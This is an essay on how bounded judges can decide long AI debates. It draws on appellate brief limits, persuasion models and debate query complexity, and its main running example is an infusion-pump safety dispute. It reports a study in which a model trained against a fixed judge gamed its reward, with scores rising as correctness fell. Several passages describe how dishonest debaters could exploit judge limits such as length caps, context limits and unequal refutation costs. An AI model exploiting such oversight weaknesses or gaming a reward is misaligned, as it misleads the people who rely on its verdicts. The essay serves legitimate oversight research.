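# How Judges Who Cannot Read Everything Should Decide Long Debates Between AI Systems

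## Debate, critique and the judge who cannot read everything

Debate and critique are methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks one. In a critique, one AI system lists flaws in a piece of work and the judge decides whether those flaws are real. Both belong to scalable oversight, the field that studies how to assess work that the assessor could not have produced. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a typical case, an autonomous AI agent whose full output even an expert would struggle to evaluate directly.

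Suppose a hospital wants to install new software on its infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. An AI system has written a 200-page safety analysis arguing that the software cannot cause an overdose. One model attacks the analysis and another defends it. The attacker says the argument on page 143 depends on the flow sensor reporting at least once a second, but the sensor's manual allows longer gaps. The defender replies that a backup timer stops the pump during any gap. The attacker disputes this. After a few dozen such exchanges, the debate is 300 pages long, and the hospital's engineer still has to decide who is right.

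Under critique, the engineer would get a list of the attacker's objections, with nobody arguing back. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the consultant argued for each of two rival statements in separate sessions, while the judge asked questions. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as the stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and no opponent contests them.

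These arrangements overlap. In the original form of debate, the two sides choose their own answers and may agree, but many experiments assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a proposer write an answer and a critic decide whether to agree with it. They compared this with an "open" consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it produced. This is a fairer baseline than assigning the consultant an answer, because a consultant is artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would never have given.

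In every variant, the honest debater is the one defending the correct answer, and the dishonest debater is the one defending the incorrect answer. The transcript is everything the debaters wrote, whether or not the judge reads it. The record is the transcript plus the source material, which for the pump means the analysis, the program and the manuals.

### Two uses of the verdict

The engineer's verdict can be used to decide about a single output. If it is wrong, the hospital installs a dangerous pump or rejects a good one, but the error affects no other decisions. Repeating the debate can lower the risk. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched a scheme in which an AI agent works in a sealed data centre and sends out a finished research paper, which the developer uses only if it survives *n* separate debates. If a judge approved a false paper one time in five, and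 the errors were independent, the paper would survive five debates with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But independence is doubtful, because a judge who approves the pump analysis without knowing what the backup timer does will probably approve it every time.

The verdict can also serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent. When a judge supplies the score, an error in one case also affects later outputs. If the judge passes any analysis that mentions a backup timer, whether or not the timer works, training makes the model mention backup timers more often. The judge passes those analyses too, so the model increasingly produces the kinds of analysis the judge gets wrong.

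Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effect of adding a critic on mathematics problems, where they could check the true answers. Without the critic, a model wrote solutions and a weaker, fixed judge voted on each one eight times. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gave 0.75. As training went on, the reward rose while the proportion of correct solutions fell. In the second version, a critic argued against each solution and received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. (Kenton and colleagues call this debate, though it is close to critique, because the critic offers no rival answer.) The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. The gain at the peak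 is small, but it matters more that accuracy held up afterwards, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a bad answer does more harm than refusing a good one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas refusing a good answer only withholds a reward. Debate helped in three of their five pairings of models. In those three, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct answers about as often.

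### What limits the judge

A bounded judge is a person or model that decides with too little time, attention, context or knowledge to check the whole exchange. These limits can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Reading time is the simplest limit. At 500 words a page, the pump analysis has 100,000 words and the exchange 150,000. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 400 minutes for the first and 600 for the second, or 16 hours and 40 minutes in all, not counting time spent consulting the program or a manual. Checking technical prose is slower, and at half the speed the engineer needs more than 33 hours, most of a working week. This is far too slow for training, since a thousand such verdicts would take more than eight years of full-time reading even at the faster speed. The debates in experiments with people are much shorter. Carro and colleagues limited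 each debater to 100 words in each of three turns, so a judge could read the whole transcript in under three minutes.

The judges in those short debates were laypeople choosing between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%. Even with the entire debate transcript in front of them, they chose wrongly more than four times in ten. Since they had time to read everything, their errors may reflect a lack of subject knowledge or weak reasoning about what they had read.

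An AI judge can read 250,000 words in minutes, but it has a context length, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure this in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so the pump dispute comes to roughly 330,000 tokens. The largest current models can take in that much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context length of one million tokens for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. But a model may still read a text poorly even when it fits. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a range of long-text tasks. Their overall scores fell by 24.3% on average when the range of input lengths grew from 128,000 tokens to a million, with individual losses between 8.5% and 60.5%. Part of the average drop comes from models with shorter context lengths, for which the testers cut out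 the middle of the text.

A model can also overlook a decisive passage that fits within its context window. In *General Decision Models* (2026), three AI models were least accurate when the sentence containing the answer lay near the middle of the text, in inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models either the pages needed to answer a question or the entire document, which they read in batches if it was long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2% with the right pages and 75.4% with the entire document, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% and 79.1%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0% and 56.0%. Even the best model lost nearly a fifth of the marks when given the right pages. These averages probably understate how much searching a long file reduces accuracy, because about a third of the questions concern one-page documents, where the two conditions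 are identical.

Length impairs reasoning over a text more than finding things in it. In *LEAPS* (2026), models' recall held fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while their ability to follow a long chain of changes declined. Judging a debate requires following such changes. The pump's defender may concede a point on page 40, qualify the concession on page 110 and build on the original claim on page 250. A judge who recalls each passage perfectly can still lose track of which claims stand.

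Tests of judging itself give a less uniform picture. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, had four open models choose the better of two answers about a long text. At 4,000 tokens all four had fallen below 50%, the rate for guessing, although the models also often broke the required answer format, so part of the drop may reflect malformed verdicts. Newer judges do much better. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports these accuracies on a benchmark of long-context judging:

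| Judge | 4K tokens (59 items) | 8K (59 items) | 16K (48 items) | 32K (41 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% |

With 41 items, the margin of error is 12 to 15 points either way, so GPT-5.6's four-point drop is no evidence of a decline, and even Haiku's 14-point drop could be chance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of length on four strong judges varied by dataset, with no general rule that longer is worse. None of these tests used a debate transcript, in which one of the two debaters may be trying to mislead the reader.

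### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and gave a reason why the judge might not need to read everything. In their zero-sum game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then names a winner. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and counterarguments as a tree. Fully justifying the right answer takes the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone, but a single debate follows only one path from the root to a tip.

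Suppose the claim that the pump is safe depends on ten supporting claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels, which puts 10,000 small claims at the bottom. If the top claim is false, at least one of the ten beneath it is false, and the attacker names that one. The defender has to support it with ten more, the attacker again names a false one, and after four steps the judge faces a single small fact, such as whether the manual allows a two-second gap. The judge has seen no evidence about the other 9,999 claims, but can reasonably ignore them because an attacker who wanted to win would have gone to the weakest point. This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they think experiments have to show whether it holds in a given setting.

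They also put the argument in mathematical form. Let *H* be a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If one agent offers an answer *x* and the judge checks it, the pair can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts", a class that computer scientists call NP. Debate alternates the agents: there is an *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ there is an *x*₂, and so on, such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) accepts. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play this covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which most researchers believe to be a much larger class. (Later proofs deal with how little of a debate the judge has to inspect.)

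A small experiment supported the same conclusion. An image classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two agents picked the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had declared in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. Neither agent could fake a pixel, whereas debates in ordinary language need extra rules to prevent faked evidence.

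The argument depends on three conditions. The attacker must be able to find the false claim, which is impossible with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. The judge must get the last small fact right. The debaters must also stay on one path. Under the 2018 proposal, an agent that switches to a new line of argument loses, and Irving and colleagues observe that long arguments are usually long because they branch. The 300-page exchange about the pump has branched dozens of times. Somebody has to choose which branches the engineer reads, and the reasoning about a single path doesn't show that this choice will be sound. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further worry that a protocol can produce the right verdict on the disputed claim and still let the debaters select what else the transcript conveys.

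### How an appeal works

Courts of appeal also decide large disputes mostly from written documents. Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing debates. Suppose a patient receives an overdose and sues the pump's manufacturer. At trial, lawyers question witnesses, each side submits documents, and a judge or jury decides what happened and who is liable. If the losing party appeals, it becomes the appellant, and its opponent becomes the appellee or respondent.

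An appeal court works from the record, which is the evidence, filings and testimony from the court below. The appellant, the side that lost there, files a brief, a written argument that usually has a word limit. It sets out the errors the appellant says the trial court made and cites the pages of the record where they appear. The opponent files a brief in response. A panel of judges, often three, reads the briefs, checks the cited pages and may question the lawyers for an hour or less, without rehearing any witness. The panel then upholds the decision, overturns it or sends the case back. The judges generally rely on the appellant, who has a motive to find errors, and do not search the record for errors that nobody raised. The judge of a debate relies on the attacker in much the same way.

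Court practice doesn't carry over directly to AI debate, because an appeal reviews a decision already made. The appeal court asks whether the judge or jury below went wrong, and on many questions it defers to the people who saw the witnesses. An AI debate usually has no earlier decision, so an engineer who has read a third of the transcript and is still unsure has no finding to rely on.

AI debate also differs from a trial in that both debaters can be copies of one model, whereas litigants hire separate lawyers of unequal skill and cost. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both solver and critic. Copies start with the same abilities, which removes the richer litigant's advantage, though one side of a question may still be easier to argue than the other. Copies also miss the same things. If the model does not know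 that a certain flow sensor stalls in the cold, neither copy will mention it, and the engineer could read all 300 pages without learning of it.

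## Length limits and the advantage of the better summariser

The simplest way to fit a dispute into a judge's time is to limit how much each side may write. Debate experiments commonly do this (Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words a turn), and appeal courts have done it for decades. Even when both sides get the same limit, its effect on each depends on how much that side needs to say and how well it can compress it.

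### Rule 32 and the cut of 2016

In the United States, Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure limits the length of briefs in the federal courts of appeals. Under the current text, reproduced by one of these courts, the Second Circuit, in *FRAP 32. Form of Briefs, Appendices, and Other Papers*, each side may file a principal brief of up to 13,000 words or, alternatively, 30 pages. The appellant may then file a reply of up to 6,500 words. Headings, footnotes and quotations count towards the word limit, but tables of contents, lists of citations and addenda of statutes do not. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026) was working on two revisions of Rule 32, one to match new provisions on briefs from outsiders and one about single-sided printing. Neither would change the parties' word limits.

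Until December 2016 the limits were 14,000 and 7,000 words, which had replaced an older limit of 50 pages. Computers let lawyers fit more and more words on a page, and by 1998 the committee considered the page limit "virtually meaningless", according to a note quoted in Duane Morris' *A Few Words About Word Limits*. The committee switched to a word limit, based on 280 words a page. In 2014 it decided that 250 was more accurate and proposed 12,500 words. Lawyers objected, and the committee settled on 13,000, which the First Circuit's *December 1, 2016, Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* explains as 260 words a page.

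Many lawyers thought there was no mistake for the committee to correct. The Council of Appellate Lawyers, a body within the American Bar Association, traced the figure of 250 words a page to typewriters, which give every letter the same width, in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015). Professionally printed briefs in the Supreme Court averaged 280 words a page. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had worked on the 1998 rule, also denied any miscalculation. According to Sisk and Heise's *"Too Many Notes"?* (2015), he recalled that the committee had counted the words in Supreme Court briefs and drawn on an earlier Seventh Circuit rule. The present limit therefore came from an argument about typography, not from an estimate of how much a judge must read to decide correctly.

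Little reading time was at stake. At 250 words a minute, two principal briefs and a reply take 130 minutes to read at full length, compared with 140 under the old limits. A council member quoted a Seventh Circuit handbook according to which judges read the briefs in six cases for each day of oral argument. The cut saves at most an hour across six cases. A full set of briefs, at 32,500 words, is only about a fifth as long as the exchange about the infusion pump.

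Judges who favour short briefs argue that long ones harm the writer as well as the reader. Sisk and Heise quote Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, who warned that judges take a long brief as a sign of a weak case. Patricia Wald, a former chief judge in the District of Columbia, wanted briefs to be short and punchy but also to include everything that counts, and admitted that the two demands might seem inconsistent.

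The lawyers answered that a cap does not make anyone write better. The Council of Appellate Lawyers argued that an unskilled writer makes the same mistakes in 12,500 words as in 14,000, while a skilled one with a complicated case loses space the case needs. Courts also hear oral argument less often than they used to, so the brief may be the party's only chance to persuade. According to the ABA Journal, lawyers repeatedly complained that they would have to leave out arguments that could have won. Martin Siegel, an appellate lawyer whom Sisk and Heise quote, explains why this is hard to avoid: judges want the quickest route to a correct decision, but the lawyer doesn't know in advance which route that is. An AI debater that has trained against the same judge for thousands of rounds would have a much better idea, at least of which route persuades that judge.

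The Second, Seventh, Ninth and Federal Circuits, which include some of the country's busiest courts, announced in 2016 that they would opt out of the cut and keep the 14,000-word limit, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2016). Duane Morris' *Length Matters* gives the Ninth Circuit's limits as 14,000 and 7,000 words. Under the 2016 amendments, a circuit may accept briefs longer than the national limit but may not refuse a brief that complies with it.

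A party can also ask to exceed the limit. The committee expected courts to allow this in complex cases, such as those where a party has a lot of background to explain or several opposing briefs to answer, but permission can be hard to get. The Third Circuit's *Notice to Counsel* keeps in force a 2012 order that discourages such requests and reserves them for extraordinary circumstances. One lawyer who responded to the council's survey said permission was nearly impossible to obtain in the Eighth and Tenth Circuits, and approved of this. The council added that the people who rule on these requests may not yet know anything about the case, which makes it hard for them to tell whether it needs the extra words.

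### Do shorter briefs win?

Sisk and Heise tested the judges' advice against results. They took a random sample of civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided between 2010 and 2013, with lawyers on both sides, and recorded how each judge voted. Of the 816 votes in the main sample, 34.4% were to reverse the lower court at least in part. Briefs averaged 10,355 words for appellants who won a judge's vote and 8,776 for those who lost it. Every appellant with a brief under 3,000 words lost. The reversal rate was nearly 55% for briefs of 10,001 to 11,000 words and around 45% for those of 12,001 to 14,000.

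The link remained after controlling for the type of issue, the stage at which the lower court had decided, the kinds of party, the lawyers' experience and whether the court heard oral argument. The length of the opponent's brief made no significant difference. The sample is smaller than the 816 votes suggest, because most came from panels of three and together they represent only about 270 appeals.

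Sisk and Heise think it absurd to conclude that extra words cause success. They prefer the explanation that difficult cases produce both long briefs and more reversals, since a complicated judgment has more places where it could be wrong and takes longer to criticise. Their controls include whether the court heard oral argument and whether it published its opinion, but these are rough signs of difficulty at best.

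Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, extended the work to the Second and Eighth Circuits and added measures of how complex the case had been at trial. They again found no evidence that short briefs persuade better, and some indication that long ones help appellants, mainly near the top of the length range. But complex trial proceedings were, if anything, associated with votes to uphold the decision, which makes it harder to explain the pattern by case difficulty. They suggest that a long brief may instead indicate that the lower court's decision was vulnerable in ways their data do not record. Earlier work on the Ninth Circuit had also linked briefs that raised more issues with defeat. These results fit the idea that appellants do well by arguing a few issues at length, though they could also mean that lawyers with one strong issue see no need to add others.

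These studies don't measure which side was right, which matters for a judge of AI debates. A reversal shows that the appellant persuaded the panel, and a long brief could win reversals for bad appeals as well as good ones. The studies therefore give reason to doubt that writers can keep briefs short without hurting their chances of winning, but they can't show whether a length limit makes decisions more accurate.

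### Six points against four

A length limit can hurt the side that is right. Suppose the right side has six sound points and the wrong side has four, all of equal weight. A judge who reads all ten decides correctly. If each side may print only three points, the judge sees a tie, even though both sides wrote equally well and neither said anything false.

Now suppose that the sides differ in skill. Each point the right side prints gets across to the judge with probability 0.5, and each point the wrong side prints with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. If each side prints three points, the right side has more points get across than its opponent about 4% of the time, for example when two of its points get across and at most one of its opponent's does. The sides are level about 19% of the time, and the right side is behind about 76% of the time.

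The same arithmetic without the cap separates the effect of lost space from the effect of lost clarity. In the rows with equal skill, every point gets across with probability 0.7. (Rounding makes some rows add up to 99 or 101.)

| Points printed | Chance that a point gets across (right, wrong) | Right side ahead | Level | Wrong side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.7, 0.7 | 74% | 17% | 9% |
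| Three each | 0.7, 0.7 | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| All ten | 0.5, 0.9 | 21% | 26% | 54% |
| Three each | 0.5, 0.9 | 4% | 19% | 76% |

The skill gap hurts the clumsy but correct side more than the length cap does. Lifting the cap raises that side's win rate from 4% to 21%, so it still usually loses. The cap removes its one advantage, which is having more sound points to make.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on all ten points weighing the same. If the right side has one decisive point, such as a page in the sensor manual that contradicts the safety analysis, three slots are enough. A cap can also help the right side when its opponent relies on volume. If the right side has three strong points and its opponent has ten weak ones, a reader who only counts points would favour the weak case, and a limit of three each at least prevents that. So a cap is most dangerous when the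 correct answer depends on the balance of many modest considerations, as when a hospital compares two pumps that each have merits, and much safer when a single proven flaw settles the matter.

### What a judge can infer from silence

Economists have studied a related problem, in which the parties know the facts and the decision maker does not. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. In its setting the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one.

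Competition is unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what information exists and what the parties want. Suppose the engineer knows that the pump's manufacturer ran ten safety tests and published only seven results. A sophisticated engineer assumes that the other three went badly. The manufacturer then gains by publishing any of the three that went better than the engineer assumes, and by the same logic ends up revealing nearly everything.

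The reasoning fails if the engineer has never heard of the cold-weather test, because she then won't notice that it is missing. Adding a second party does not generally fix this, since two manufacturers whose pumps both stall in the cold would each keep quiet about it. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, every fact helps one of them, and that party will disclose it, so even a naive decision maker can reach the right conclusion. Debate tries to create this opposition by making one side's gain the other's loss.

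A tight length limit weakens both mechanisms. The engineer can no longer assume that a missing result is a bad one, because the manufacturer may have run out of room. An opponent willing to reveal ten facts may be able to fit only three. To learn from a short debate, the judge needs another way to interpret what the parties leave out.

### Debates with room for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked what rules a judge should set when there is too little time to hear everything. In their model, five aspects each favour one of two outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. For example, a hospital is choosing between pump A and pump B on five equally important tests. Each pump's advocate knows all five results, cannot lie, and may cite only tests that its own pump won. The judge knows none of the results and has time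 for two arguments in total.

Five tests have 32 possible sets of results, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead the judge to the wrong choice. For each procedure, they looked for the best rule the judge could announce in advance about which arguments would win.

| Procedure | Rule for winning | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate speaks | Cite any two tests | 10 |
| One advocate speaks | Cite two tests from 1, 2 and 3, or cite both 4 and 5 | 4 |
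| Both speak at once, one test each | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One speaks, then the other answers | Best possible rule | 3 |

The first rule fails whenever A won exactly two tests, which happens in ten of the 32 cases. The second rule requires the same amount of reading but fails in only four cases. If A won three or more tests, at least two must be in the same group, so a deserving pump never loses. An undeserving pump wins only if its two victories are in the same group.

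The best procedure of all is a statement followed by a reply. It works only if the judge restricts which replies count. In one optimal version, A's advocate cites a test, and B's advocate wins only by citing a test from a fixed list:

| A's advocate cites | B's advocate must answer with |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Test 2 | Test 3 or 5 |
| Test 3 | Test 4 |
| Test 4 | Test 2 or 5 |
| Test 5 | Test 1 or 4 |

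Suppose A won tests 1, 2 and 4, and its advocate cites test 1. B's advocate can answer only with test 2, which B lost, so A rightly wins even though B won tests 3 and 5. Now suppose A won only tests 1 and 4. B rightly wins whichever one A's advocate cites, because B's advocate can answer test 1 with test 2, and test 4 with test 2 or test 5.

A judge who only counted arguments would learn nothing from such an exchange, since each side always has one. The judge learns from which reply the second speaker was able to give. When A's advocate cites test 1 and B's advocate responds with test 3, the judge can infer that B lost test 2 as well. This is why a reply should have to answer the point in dispute. If each side can choose its reply freely, it can show its best result without revealing how many others it has. The requirement helps even though the five tests are independent, so that test 2 bears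 no more on test 1 than test 3 does.

Glazer and Rubinstein found signs that people already reason like this. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown a decline in Bangkok. The students could answer with equally good evidence from Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group chose Brussels. A third group had to answer a report about Tuesday's television programmes with one about Wednesday or Thursday, and 69% picked Wednesday. Being closer in place or time doesn't make the evidence stronger, but a debater who skips the nearest case seems to be admitting that it supports the opponent.

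The intuition is less useful than it looks, because the optimal list of replies is arbitrary and nobody would arrive at it by common sense. Glazer and Rubinstein also tested a rule that can be stated in plain words: a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. That rule gives seven wrong decisions out of 32, compared with four when the judge hears a single speaker under a good rule. A loose demand to "stay on topic" may therefore lead to more errors than hearing only one side under a well-chosen rule.

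Their paper also describes a procedure that never errs. One advocate lists three tests that it says its pump won, and this time it may lie. The other wins by showing that its own pump won one of the three, so only one result ever needs proof. The same idea lets the right side win in the six-against-four example. One side has to list six points in its favour, and the other tries to disprove one of them. A side with only four points must include at least two false ones, so only the side that really has six survives.

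Skill still matters under this rule, but less. Suppose a coin toss decides who makes the list, nobody can fake a refutation, and the right side's refutations get across only half the time. The right side then wins whenever it makes the list and half the time when it has to refute, so the judge errs in a quarter of cases. Under the cap of three points each, the same side came out behind in 76% of cases.

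### Checking one claim out of two

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a judge who hears a single speaker and can check one fact. For example, a job applicant says he performed well in two previous jobs. The employer wants to hire him only if both claims are true, but has time to interview just one former employer. The applicant wants the job whether or not the claims are true, and nothing deters him from lying.

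Some error is unavoidable. Consider three applicants: one was good in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. The two weaker applicants can tell exactly the same story as the strong one. Once the employer has heard it, she can reject it, which wrongs the strong applicant. If she accepts after checking the first job, the applicant who was good only there gets through, and if she accepts after checking the second, the other one does. Glazer and Rubinstein call the general result the L-principle. If μ is the probability of a mistake about a given applicant, then under any rule whatever

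μ(good, good) + μ(good, bad) + μ(bad, good) ≥ 1.

Checking at random reaches this minimum. The employer asks about both jobs, tosses a coin to decide which to check, and hires unless the check refutes the claim. The employer always hires the strong applicant and hires each of the two weaker ones half the time.

For claims with two parts, the employer can also guarantee that she is wrong no more than a third of the time. Let δ be the share of applicants who deserve the job. Rejecting everyone gives an error rate of δ. Checking at random never turns away a deserving applicant and lets through at most half of the others, for an error rate of at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of those two numbers is at most one third, reached when δ is one third.

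Tossing a coin to choose which fact to check isn't always best. Suppose each of an applicant's two jobs has a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and he deserves to be hired if the scores add up to at least 1. Without listening to him, the employer does best by checking one job and hiring him if its score is at least one half, and she errs a quarter of the time. She does no better if he reports both scores and she checks one at random. If she instead lets him choose which job to prove and requires a score of at least two thirds, her error rate falls to one sixth. Random checking helps when neither fact means much alone. For example, a judge who must decide whether two witnesses contradict each other learns nothing by checking one of them, unless a lawyer has first committed to what both of them said.

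This suggests that debates with length caps should limit explanation and evidence more tightly than claims. A full list of a party's claims is short, and the opponent can refute specific entries, or a random check can show them to be false. Explanation and evidence take up most of the words, and the judge can ask for them on only a few entries.

### When equal limits are unfair

Equal space is fair only if both sides need the same amount of it. A false claim often takes far fewer words to make than to refute. "The backup timer has never worked below freezing" is eight words long. To answer it, the pump's defender may have to explain what the timer does, which tests covered it, at what temperatures, and why a failed test from an earlier model does not apply.

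Suppose a false objection takes 50 words and its refutation takes 300. If each side has 1,200 words, the attacker can raise 24 objections and the defender can answer four. Doubling the limit allows 48 objections and eight answers. The defender can answer only one sixth of the objections under any equal limit, because each refutation takes six times as many words as an objection. If the judge treats unanswered objections as conceded, the defender loses every time.

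A side with more parties can also get more words. If three manufacturers file separate briefs in a federal appeal, they have up to 39,000 words between them, while a single patient on the other side has 13,000. Appellants also have a harder task than their opponents. Sisk and Heise point out that an appellant must overcome the court's general tendency to uphold decisions, set out the facts and the law, and guess which route to reversal will appeal to the judges. They therefore expected a lower word limit to hurt appellants most.

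Rule 32 already compensates for some of this, since the reply brings the appellant's total to 19,500 words, 50% more than the opponent's. A right of reply also lets a party answer distortions it could not have foreseen. In AI debate, the last speaker could use its turn to make a new false claim that nobody can answer, so the judge would have to disregard anything new in a final reply. Glazer and Rubinstein's results support a stricter rule, under which the reply must address a particular point, though they also show that the choice of rule matters a good deal.

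Letting debaters request extra space works well when a case's difficulty is hard to predict. Courts can ration extra space through motions because lawyers file few appeals and have reputations to protect. But if more words raised its chance of winning, a debater in training would learn to ask every time. The judge, like the council, would also have to rule on the request before knowing the case. One solution is to require the debater to name the objection it has no room to answer, so that the judge can look at that objection alone.

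Word limits can also depend on how much work each side has to do. When both sides appeal, the appellee has to defend one part of the judgment and attack another in a single brief, and the First Circuit lists the limit for that brief as 15,300 words, 2,300 more than for an ordinary principal brief. A debate protocol could go further and give the defender 300 words for every objection the attacker raises. This would remove the attacker's advantage in words, but the attacker would still control the length of the transcript, since 24 objections would bring 7,200 words of answers.

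The judge therefore needs a cap on the number of objections as well. A judge who can read 3,000 words has room for eight objections and eight full answers, which total 2,800 words. The cap does not hurt an attacker that has found one real flaw, provided it can tell which of its objections identifies that flaw.

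## Checking a few points of a long transcript

A word limit reduces the judge's reading by making the debaters write less. The alternative is to let the debaters write as much as they like and have the judge read only a few parts. If an opponent who knows where the flaw is points the judge to it, the judge may need to read almost nothing, at least in mathematical models of debate.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits (zeros and ones). The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits of input and transcript that a judge must inspect to decide the debate correctly. The honest debater must be able to win on every possible input, whatever the opponent does. Only the bits the judge inspects count, so the debaters can write millions of pages without adding to the judge's work.

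### Pointing to one false step

Suppose the pump's log lists every dose it gave, and the defender claims that the total was 9 millilitres. The defender has to write out the whole addition. With only four doses, it might look like this:

| Step | Dose in the log | True total | Total the defender writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The last two totals are both wrong, but only step 3 is a false step, because step 4 correctly adds 4 to the 5 from step 3. The attacker names step 3. The judge reads the total from step 2 and the dose and new total from step 3, sees that 5 plus 1 is not 5, and rules for the attacker.

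A defender with a wrong final answer must have written a false step, because if every step followed from the ones before it, the final answer would be right. An honest defender writes no false steps, so an attacker who challenges any of its steps loses. Skill at finding errors matters a great deal, but skill at summarising gives neither side an advantage, since the judge never reads a summary.

This is cross-examination in one of its two senses: one debater writes out every step and the other points to a false one. (In the other sense, it means questioning separate copies of a debater.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply it to any calculation that breaks down into small steps, each of which turns two bits into one. If there are *s* steps, the attacker needs log₂ *s* bits to name one of them, since each bit of the pointer halves the number of candidates. The judge reads the pointer, the one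 bit that the defender wrote for that step, and the two bits that went into it. Everyone knows in advance what operation each step performs, so the judge reads at most

log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a calculation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

A judge without a pointer does far worse. A judge who checks 20 steps at random reads 60 bits but has only a 20/1,048,576 chance, or about 0.00002, of finding a single false step. For an even chance of finding it, the judge would have to check more than half a million steps.

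### How few bits are enough

The same trick can shorten the judge's own reasoning. If deciding a debate requires a long calculation over the whole transcript, the defender can write out that calculation as the judge would have performed it, and the attacker can point to a false step. If the calculation has *m* steps, the judge now reads log₂(*m*) + 3 bits instead of working through every step. Repeating the trick on this smaller job gains nothing further.

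Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive their main theorem from this. The problems that a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE, the class that the 2018 debate proposal covers, by giving the computer a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not on its contents. The theorem means that if a judge of manageable speed can settle a question through a debate of manageable length, then some debate can settle it before a judge who reads only a tiny part of the transcript.

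The word "proportional" does not specify the constant. For an input of a million bits, the paper gives around 20 as the number of queries a judge needs, however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum. The protocol above requires 43 bits if the calculation takes a trillion steps and 63 if it takes a billion billion, which are still very small numbers.

The minimum comes from counting the places a judge could look. The first place is fixed. The second can depend on the bit the judge found at the first, so there are up to two possibilities for the second place, four for the third, and so on. Across all possible inputs, a judge that reads 19 bits could therefore visit at most 2¹⁹ − 1, or 524,287, places. If the input has a million bits, at least 475,000 of them could never affect the verdict. If changing any single bit can change the right answer, as it does when the question is whether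 the number of ones is odd, such a judge must sometimes be wrong.

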